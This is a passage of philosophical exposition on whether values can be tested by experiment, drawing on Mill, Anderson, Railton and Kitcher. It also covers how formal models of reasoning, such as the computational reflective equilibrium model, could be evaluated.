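They could also ask which rule a person would choose if she didn't know which of the three she was going to be. If she is equally likely to be any of them, she can expect 7 on average under the unequal rule and 6 under the equal one. The economist John Harsanyi thought a rational person in this position would choose the rule with the higher average. The philosopher John Rawls thought people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place should guard against the worst outcome. The dispute about sharing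 then becomes one about how much risk to accept, and the figures are compatible with both answers.

### What tests can rule out

People who can't agree on a score may still agree that some options are bad. The table adds two more rules.

| Shares | Total | Worst-off person | Gap between highest and lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 1 | 9 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
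| 9, 7, 6 | 22 | 6 | 3 |

The three people can discard the rule that gives them 5 each, because the equal rule gives everyone more and is just as equal. The last rule seems even better, because it has a higher total than the unequal rule and nobody gets less than under the equal rule. But someone who objects to inequality itself may still prefer 6 each. Agreement across scores helps eliminate options, but how many depends on which scores people are willing to consider.

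Tests can also expose false beliefs that support a value. Suppose a woman favours the unequal rule only because she thinks the two productive people would stop working under any other rule, leaving the third with nothing. If a trial of the equal rule gives everyone 6, she no longer has a reason to oppose it. But the trial won't change the mind of someone who thinks the productive two deserve more because they do most of the work.

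Real experiments often mix the two kinds of disagreement. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats the systems of paid work that replaced slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments, and asks what people thought they were testing. Jamaica's planters judged free labour by sugar production, which fell after emancipation as many freed people left the plantations to farm for themselves. By that measure, free labour was doing badly, but for many freed people, being able to leave was a large part of what freedom meant. Anderson argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret them.

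### Experiments in living

The idea of testing values by living according to them comes from John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try different ways of life and prove the worth of each in practice. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, Anderson (1991) develops this into an account of how experience can count for or against a view of what is good, using Mill's own life as her main example.

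Mill's father brought him up on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, which held that pleasures differ in amount but not in kind. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about. He realised he wouldn't, and fell into a long depression. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* attributes the crisis to Mill's discovery that he could not psychologically live by Bentham's view. Reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover, and he came to think that a good life requires cultivating character and feeling.

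This test has some force because it uses a standard Bentham accepted. His philosophy was supposed to promote happiness, and it made Mill miserable. But a follower of Bentham could reply that poetry was simply a source of pleasure that Mill's education had neglected. She could also say that Bentham was right about what is good even if people who think about it all the time end up unhappy. Anderson's approach has a reasonable answer to the second reply. People want a view of the good partly to live by it, so a view that nobody could live by would fail at something its defenders care about.

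But Mill's experience doesn't show that nobody could live by Bentham's view. Schliesser (2024) remarks in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* on how first-personal such experiments are. Mill was one man with a very unusual education, and others might have flourished on the same principles.

Anderson's later work is about whole societies. *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (Anderson, 2013) describes how nearly the whole world came to believe in the 19th century that people have a right not to be enslaved. Most people today think this was moral learning, but they can't prove it by pointing out that the new belief matches their own. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) proposes judging the process that led to the change instead. If people changed their minds because they learned something or overcame a bias, that is a reason to think the result was progress.

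Slaveholders profited from slavery, so they would probably have approved of it whether or not it was wrong. We can therefore distrust their approval without first assuming that slavery was wrong. A debate that includes no slaves will also miss much of the harm slavery does. These are good reasons to prefer one process for deciding on values to another, and they rely mostly on facts about how people make mistakes. But someone who knows how slavery harms the slaves and doesn't care has made a different kind of mistake. To say that he should care, we have to judge that the slaves' suffering matters as much as his profits.

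### What would a fully informed person want?

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) tries to explain what is good for a person in terms of facts that she could discover by experience. On his account, something is good for her if a fully informed and perfectly rational version of her would want her to seek it in her actual circumstances.

His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him although he doesn't want them. The informed Lonnie gives advice for someone in the real Lonnie's position because the two may need different things. For instance, the informed Lonnie doesn't need more information.

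Lonnie can also discover what is good for him by accident. He drinks milk and feels worse, then buys 7-Up because the brand is familiar, and feels better. After several trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, even if he never learns why they help. Railton thinks people's wants often move closer to their interests through this kind of trial and error.

Lonnie already wants to feel better, so information only has to correct his choice of means. It is less clear that information would settle what a person should want for its own sake. Railton suggests that people who come to share more beliefs tend to share more desires too, so complete information might determine most of a person's desires, but he admits this is uncertain. Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton's account of what is good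 for its own sake either has trouble explaining why a person should care about her informed self's wishes or becomes circular.

Railton then extends the account from one person's good to moral rightness. He holds that an act is right to the extent that it would be rational from a fully informed point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. He acknowledges that this standard maximises the sum of people's good and that his argument presupposes a particular moral theory. If the shares in the example measure how well off each person is, his standard favours the unequal rule. But someone could accept everything he says about Lonnie and still think that the worst-off person should come first, because Lonnie's experience with milk has no bearing on whose good should take priority.

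### People who adapt and people who change

People sometimes come to want less because they have never been able to get much. Philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which nearly half of the widowers, but hardly any of the widows, described their health as poor or indifferent, even though the widows tended to be more deprived.

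A bad arrangement can score well because people have adapted to it. Suppose the person who gets 1 under the unequal rule has stopped expecting more and now reports the same satisfaction as someone who gets 6. Scored by the three people's reported satisfaction, the unequal rule totals 26 and the equal rule 18, and the worst-off person scores the same under both. In an experiment in living that relied on such reports, the person's low expectations would count as a benefit of the unequal rule.

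Railton can explain part of what has gone wrong. He notes that people raised in a way that kept their wants from matching their interests may feel no frustration even when their society disregards those interests. If a woman is content only because she doesn't know what better food or an education would do for her, her fully informed self would want more for her. But another woman may know all this and still want little, because she thinks her husband's wishes matter more than hers. Information will correct that belief only if it is a factual mistake.

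We also shouldn't dismiss all contentment that follows a loss. Someone who becomes disabled may find new aims and live well by them, and her satisfaction is good evidence about her life. To treat her case differently from the wife's, we need a view about which ways of forming desires to trust. Anderson's advice to look at the process helps. The husband benefits from his wife's low expectations and may have encouraged them, so her contentment is weaker evidence that the marriage is good for her, but this doesn't tell us what she ought to want.

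Experiences can also change the person who is supposed to judge them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as whether to have a child. A person can't know in advance what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about. Suppose a woman without children rates her life at 8 out of 10 and thinks parenthood would be a 5. If she had a child, she would rate parenthood at 9 and her old life at 4. She would think she chose well either way.

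Asking parents whether they are satisfied wouldn't tell her which ratings to use. If she compares the 8 with the 9, she assumes that she would use the scale the same way before and after. She also assumes that it is good to acquire desires that her life will satisfy better. If so, there would be reason to give your partner socks along with a pill that makes her want them.

Mill thought that people who have experienced two pleasures can judge which is better. But a person who has tried two ways of life has been changed by at least one of them, and the order in which they tried them may affect their judgment. Someone who enters a monastery after raising a family may judge the two lives differently from someone who leaves a monastery to raise one. Railton acknowledges that giving someone full information may disturb the very desires we want to measure. He also acknowledges that his hope of reaching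 full information by small steps depends on the order of the steps not mattering, though it may well matter for choices like parenthood.

### Morality as a solution to problems

Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, looks for a standard in the history of morality. He thinks our distant ancestors lived in groups like those of chimpanzees. They cared about each other enough to live together but often ignored each other's wishes, which Kitcher calls altruism failures. These failures led to fights and long efforts to make peace. In his reconstruction, people reduced them by agreeing on simple rules, such as sharing food and not starting violence. He admits this story is partly speculative.

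On this view, morality is a kind of technology, and moral progress means making it do its job better. Engineers can improve transport without knowing what a perfect vehicle would be, and people can likewise improve their morality without a list of moral truths. Kitcher's examples include the end of an ancient punishment under which a man who killed someone's child had to lose a child of his own. Punishing the killer himself seems an improvement.

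But morality came to serve other purposes over time. As groups divided up work and produced more, people came to want chances to develop their talents, and this led to inequality. Kitcher compares the resulting conflict to the one between speed and safety in transport. Choosing between the sharing rules could involve the same conflict if the unequal rule lets two people develop their talents while the equal rule meets everyone's needs.

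Kitcher considers two simple ways to define progress when functions conflict. If a change counts as progress only when no function suffers, the three people can't make progress by switching in either direction. If a change counts as progress whenever some function improves, switching to the unequal rule and switching back are both progress. Kitcher rejects both definitions and concludes that we need a view about which functions matter more, and that philosophers can only propose one for discussion.

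Kitcher proposes giving priority to morality's original function, which is to remedy altruism failures, and argues that the parts of his proposal fit together. O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues, in *Deus Ex Machina*, reply that coherence and continuity with the past may pick out his view but don't justify it. Harsh and simple moral codes can be coherent too. The abolition of slavery broke sharply with existing practice, yet we call it progress, and we would still do so if it had made our morality less coherent. O'Connor and colleagues think we call it progress because it fits the values we hold most dear.

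It can even be unclear whether an altruism failure has occurred. Kitcher describes John Woolman, an 18th-century Quaker who felt uneasy when his employer asked him to write a contract for the sale of a slave, and who went on to campaign against slavery for most of his life. His opponents knew that slaves didn't want to be slaves, but denied that ignoring those wishes was a moral failure. They could have accepted Kitcher's standard and still disagreed with Woolman about whether slavery violated it.

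Stable injustice is a harder case for Kitcher. A ruling elite can keep the peace by frightening people whose wishes it ignores. Kitcher says this treats only the symptoms of altruism failures. Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, objects that if people invented morality to prevent the harms of conflict, repression that prevents those harms serves the same purpose. In Kitcher's story, early groups needed every adult's cooperation, so they could keep the peace only by taking everyone's wishes into account. Once some people had enough power to ignore others, they could keep the peace without considering everyone's wishes. Buchanan points out that remedying altruism failures for its own sake then looks like a moral commitment, which Kitcher's history was supposed to explain.

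Railton expects unjust societies to face pressure to change, because groups whose interests they disregard may become discontented and organise. He thinks we can therefore use history, with caution, as something like experimental evidence. But he also notes that upbringing or repression can prevent unrest, and that plantation slavery in the Americas lasted for hundreds of years. So an arrangement's survival is poor evidence that it is just, as in the evolutionary models where unequal shares were stable. Railton's account doesn't require steady moral progress, but Kitcher's does need progress over the long term, and in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) doubt that this is likely.

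### Measuring meaning in life

Psychologists measure meaning in life mostly by asking people about it. In a widely used questionnaire that Michael Steger and colleagues published in 2006, people rate ten statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Half the statements are about whether they feel their lives have meaning, and half are about whether they are looking for it. Researchers can use the answers to test, for example, whether people with a strong sense of meaning are less often depressed.

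In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the philosopher Susan Wolf argues that to have a meaningful life, a person must be actively engaged in something that she loves and that is worth loving. Richard Taylor had imagined the gods making Sisyphus enjoy rolling his stone up the hill forever. This Sisyphus could give the highest possible rating when asked how meaningful his life feels. On Wolf's view, his life still lacks meaning because rolling the stone achieves nothing of value.

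The questionnaire is still relevant to Wolf's theory, because it might detect that a doctor who saves many lives but feels no connection to her work lacks something Wolf considers necessary. But it doesn't measure the worth of what people do. If researchers asked a panel to rate the worth of different activities, they would be measuring the panel's opinions.

Someone who thinks that meaning is just a feeling of fulfilment can say that the questionnaire measures nearly the right thing, and that Sisyphus's life has become meaningful. If psychologists found that fulfilled people live ten years longer, Wolf could accept the result and still reject this view, because the finding would be a reason to seek fulfilment but wouldn't show that meaning consists of nothing else.

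### Doesn't science depend on values too?

The best reply to the argument from the choice of score is that it seems to count equally against experiments in science. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam argued that scientists also rely on values, such as coherence and simplicity, when they choose between theories. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements, so a physicist who draws a straight line through hers is relying on simplicity. The philosopher A. J. Ayer claimed that people can argue about moral questions only if they presuppose some system of values, and Railton similarly replies that the same is true of scientific questions. If relying on values doesn't make experiments worthless in physics, it shouldn't make them worthless in ethics.

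This reply succeeds against the view that a test must be free of values to teach us anything. People can't justify all their standards at once, in science or in ethics, but they can use some to criticise others. Mill did this when he gave up part of Bentham's philosophy because it had failed to make him happy.

Scientists can often check one of their values against another that they share. The simple heuristic Take The Best, for example, was less accurate than regression on old cases but more accurate on new ones, which is evidence that a simple method can be worth using. Someone who prefers complicated methods has reason to take that result seriously, because she also wants correct predictions. Philosophers disagree about how to score predictions, including whether the score should be strictly proper, but under every score in that dispute, a credence of 0.9 in something true does better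 than a credence of 0.1.

People in ethics agree to some extent about which outcomes are better. Almost everyone would rather give three people 6 each than 5 each. This agreement covers fewer cases in ethics than in applied science, but people can disagree in applied science too, for example when one medical test misses fewer cancers and another causes fewer false alarms. More trials would give doctors better estimates of both error rates, but doctors and patients would still have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer.

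Accurate predictions are also useful to people with different aims. Someone who wants the highest total and someone who wants to protect the worst-off both need to know what each sharing rule will produce, so both have a reason to trust whichever method predicts this best. Neither needs the other's way of scoring the rules to get what they want.

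## How could a formal model of philosophical reasoning be tested?

Philosophers reason about which rules for acting and believing to adopt, and one could try to describe that reasoning precisely enough for a computer to follow. One working model does this for reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they agree. Simulations show that the method is consistent and often finds the views that score best by its own standard, but they don't show that these views are more likely to be true. The best evidence on that would come from philosophical questions that people later answered in some other way, though such questions may be unlike the rest of philosophy.

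### Why is there no accepted model?

The computer scientist Wei Dai points out that mathematics and science have formal models of good reasoning, while philosophy has nothing comparable. In mathematics, logic and set theory define what counts as a proof, so a computer can check one line by line. The model for science is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. It gives every computer program n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more, and then discards programs that don't match the data so far. No computer could do the full calculation, and Dai accepts that both models are far from perfect. But he thinks this kind of understanding helps people make faster progress in these fields and build AI that is good at them.

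A formal model of philosophical reasoning is hard to test partly because philosophers rarely find out that they were wrong. A chemist's experiment can fail, and a mathematician's colleague can find a gap in her proof. But in Newcomb's problem, both sides agree about who ends up with the money and still disagree about what to do. Questions also tend to leave philosophy once people find a dependable way to answer them, as many questions about matter and the mind did, so the remaining questions are those with the least feedback. Even logical induction has an easier task, because proofs eventually settle many of the claims it assigns credences to.

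The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is less unusual than this suggests. On his view, philosophers who study parts and wholes are studying the things themselves, not our concepts of them, just as ornithologists study birds. If philosophy uses much the same methods as other sciences, AI systems that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too. Dai asks why, in that case, we understand the nature of philosophy so much less well than the nature of mathematics or physics.

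Others reply that philosophers can't take their categories for granted. Someone doing geometry can define a point and proceed, but a philosopher may have to use categories to ask what makes a category good. A defender of Williamson can answer that scientists also revise their categories, so the difference is one of degree.

But even if Williamson is right about the methods, the conclusion about AI may not follow. Two people can learn chess from the same rulebook, but if one never finds out who won her games, she will probably play worse. An AI system trained on proofs and experiments might likewise be poor at philosophy, and we wouldn't know without a test.

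### Looking for the right concepts

One proposal treats philosophical thinking as a search for concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately. It uses John Wentworth's idea of a natural abstraction. Let L₁, …, Lₙ be the details of some system and H a summary of them. The summary is good if, once we know it, the details tell us nothing more about each other:

P(L₁, …, Lₙ | H) = P(L₁ | H) × … × P(Lₙ | H).

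Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. If someone draws a coin and tosses it twice, the two results match 82% of the time, so the first is evidence about the second. "Kind of coin" is a good concept here because once we know which kind was drawn, the first toss no longer helps us predict the second.

This gives a test where there are data. One can choose the concepts using some cases and check whether they still work in others. Phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning released, would fail this test, because they had to give it positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals. A list of every detail would pass, so the summary also has to be short.

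It is much less clear how to test a view about ethics or rational choice this way. The formula doesn't tell us which details to include. In ethics, for example, someone has to decide whether a violent criminal's values belong in the data, which is itself a moral judgement. Followers of EDT and CDT can also describe Newcomb's problem with the same concepts, so the test wouldn't favour either theory.

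The proposal defines wisdom as knowing how well one's own ways of thinking tend to work. For example, a person with a clever plan might ask how clever plans usually turn out. This is easier to test if someone has kept records, as the organisers of the forecasting tournaments did.

### Reflective equilibrium as a program

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) modelled reflective equilibrium, a method that many philosophers already endorse. A person starts with some judgements about a topic and looks for principles that would account for them. Where the two conflict, she revises one or the other until they agree. Critics had complained that this method was too vague to be useful. Beisbart and colleagues cite Williamson as one source of the doubt that it has a core idea that can be worked out consistently.

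In the model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, and a set of valid arguments determines which sentences follow from which. The person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They may conflict, as long as she doesn't accept both a sentence and its negation. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as her principles.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example. Someone starts with three commitments:

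- A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may turn a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

The only other sentence on the list is the general principle that a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies the judgements about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about turning the trolley.

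The program scores every combination of theory and commitments on three measures. If there are n sentences, not counting negations, these are

- fit = 1 − (d/n)²
- system = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)²
- faithfulness = 1 − (e/n)²

The program calculates d by adding 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but the person hasn't accepted. The theory has p principles and implies c sentences, including the principles. The person has given up e of her starting commitments. Her total score is a weighted average of the three measures.

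The program first keeps the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest total. It then keeps the theory fixed and picks the best commitments, repeating these two steps until nothing changes. Freivogel gives fit a weight of 0.55, system 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. With these weights, the program adopts the general principle and accepts everything it implies, so the person ends up denying that the bystander may turn the trolley. The last column of the table shows what happens if we move 0.30 of the weight from system to faithfulness.

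| Theory and commitments | Fit | System | Faithfulness | Total with Freivogel's weights | Total with more weight on faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General principle, with the three starting judgements unchanged | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| General principle, and everything it implies | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.994 | 0.975 |
| The three judgements as the theory, and the general principle rejected | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
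| Only the judgement about the judge | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.900 |

If faithfulness has more weight, the person does best to keep all her judgements and reject the principle, even though her starting commitments and arguments are the same.

The bottom row shows a weakness in the formula. With Freivogel's weights, someone who forgets everything except the judgement about the judge scores higher than someone who keeps all three judgements as her theory. A single principle gets the maximum score for system even if it implies only itself, so the forgetful person loses points only for faithfulness.

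### How well does the program do by its own standard?

The program can get stuck because it never changes the theory and the commitments at the same time. Beisbart and colleagues therefore checked how often it ends in a best state, meaning one that no other state outscores. They call a best state a full equilibrium if its theory implies all the commitments and nothing else.

One test used a web of seven sentences in which two incompatible principles each settle five of the other six. From 500 random starting points, the program reached a best state 95% of the time and a full equilibrium about 71% of the time. When the test instead used only four sets of starting commitments and varied the weights, the rates were 88% and 57%.

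One of those four sets supports the two principles equally. The program first adopts one principle, along with an extra principle to cover a leftover judgement. It then drops the extra principle because the simpler theory scores better, and drops the leftover judgement too. A random choice between tied options decides which main principle it ends up with. Two people could therefore start with the same views, follow the same method and end up with contradictory theories.

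Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model much more widely in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They combined 200 randomly generated webs of six to nine sentences with random starting commitments, 36 settings of the weights and four versions of the model. The report's chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that the original version ended in a best state in 75% of runs, but all its runs together reached only 49% of the best states.

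The original version also compares every possible set of commitments at each step, which no person could do. For example, the philosopher Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of an article by Judith Jarvis Thomson about trolley cases has 25 sentences. A person can accept, reject or leave open each one, so the program would have to compare 3²⁵ sets, or about 850 billion. When the program could change the status of only one sentence per step, which is more realistic, it ended in a best state in just 35% of runs.

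Full equilibria were far less common than in the first simulations. *Full RE States* reports that they made up only about 9% of the original version's end points. In the earlier example, the figure had stayed at 57% or more even when the starting commitments or the weights changed, so much of the drop probably comes from the change in the webs of arguments. A random web may not contain a principle that settles nearly everything.

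The details of the formula also affect the results. Freivogel and Cacean see no justification in the original model for squaring the errors, so two of their versions leave out the squares. In these versions, every best state is a full equilibrium if fit has more weight than faithfulness, and keeps all the starting commitments if faithfulness has more weight. A slight change in the weights can therefore determine whether a person should revise her judgements at all.

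There is often no single best state. An earlier version of *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* reports ties for first place in 58% of the setups. Freivogel also compared pairs of people with different starting commitments on 13,000 random webs. The model increased agreement but didn't lead to a unique answer, and he concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several views, but not just any view. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model, in which every member of a community is sure to reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly hard to get the whole community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

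### What does consistency show?

Beisbart and colleagues mainly wanted to show that the method can be stated precisely without contradiction, and the program does show this. They also prove that the program always stops. Every change it makes to the theory or the commitments raises the total score, so it can never return to an earlier state, and there are only finitely many states.

However, this proof would work for any score. A program that gave a person a point for every false sentence she accepted would also raise her score at every change and eventually stop. Inconsistent conclusions would be a serious flaw in a model, but consistent ones are not much better evidence for it than the proof is. Many bad models are consistent, and a person can avoid contradicting herself by having very few opinions.

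Beisbart and colleagues also argue that the model's results are intuitively plausible, and suggest that one could choose the weights that make the results most plausible. If someone chose the weights that way, the plausibility of the results would no longer be much evidence for the model. Multiple regression likewise looked better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones.

### Reconstructing past debates

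One could also give the program the views and arguments that a philosopher started with and see whether it reaches the same conclusion she did. Thomson had long held that the bystander may turn the trolley, but in 2008 she argued that he may not. The program makes the same change in Freivogel's example. If it matched philosophers' changes of mind in many debates, it would probably have captured something about how they revise their views.

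But the program makes the opposite choice with different weights. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that one could account for many changes of mind by fitting the weights afterwards. A fair test would fit the weights to some debates and then apply them to others.

The result also depends on who draws up the list of sentences. Suppose we add the principle that a person may redirect an existing threat from five people to one, but may not otherwise kill one to save five. This principle implies all three starting judgements, so someone who adopts it can keep them all and score a perfect 1, whatever the weights. The program can't add the principle itself because the list is fixed, but thinking of new principles is a large part of what philosophers do.

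A model that always reached the same conclusions as past philosophers would repeat all their mistakes, so even a perfect reconstruction of their reasoning wouldn't show that the method is good. Dicher (2020) grants that reflective equilibrium partly describes how logicians work but denies that it is a viable method for logic.

### Questions that later became checkable

In the 17th century, William Molyneux asked John Locke about a man born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he gained his sight, could he tell them apart just by looking? Molyneux and Locke thought not, while Leibniz thought he could if he knew that the two shapes were in front of him. In 2011, Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues reported tests on five young people in India who had just gained sight through surgery. At first they did little better than chance at picking out by sight an object they had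 just felt.

One could give a model the arguments that were available to Locke and see which answer it produces. This would be a real test of reflective equilibrium because the program's score does not depend on whether the commitments are true, so a person could reach a full equilibrium and still get the answer wrong.

A model that guessed would be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so the test needs many of them. With 20 independent questions, a guesser has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. Hindsight is a harder problem, because the people who write down the old arguments may know the answer and make the winning side's case look stronger. A language model may also have read the answer. To avoid hindsight, a tester could record a model's answers to questions that are still open and wait for the evidence.

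Questions that people can eventually check may also be unusual. Molyneux's question, for example, turned out to be largely about how the brain learns to see. A good record on such questions would give some reason to trust a model's reasoning elsewhere. But it would be weaker evidence that the model reasons well about whether the worst-off should have priority, because people who disagree about that may agree on all the facts.

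### Blind judgement by experts

When nobody can check the answer to a question, a tester could ask philosophers to grade arguments about it without telling them which came from a model and which from other philosophers. High grades for the model's arguments would show that they meet the standards experts apply, which is worth knowing because experts can notice a missing premise or an overlooked objection.

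A poor model could still score well if its output is fluent or fits the judges' prejudices. In *Reflective equilibrium*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) take the popularity of reflective equilibrium as a sign that its main idea fits the inclinations of many philosophers. Judges with those inclinations might approve of a model that follows the method even if the method doesn't lead to the truth. The choice of judges could also decide the result, since a panel of two-boxers may give arguments for one-boxing lower grades than a panel of one-boxers would.

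The tester could reduce these problems by choosing judges from both sides and counting only the faults that both sides recognise. She could also add arguments with deliberate mistakes. If the judges missed most of these, their approval of the model's arguments would mean little. A two-boxer can usually tell when an argument for two-boxing assumes its conclusion, so asking judges to find faults would be more informative than asking them which conclusions they accept.
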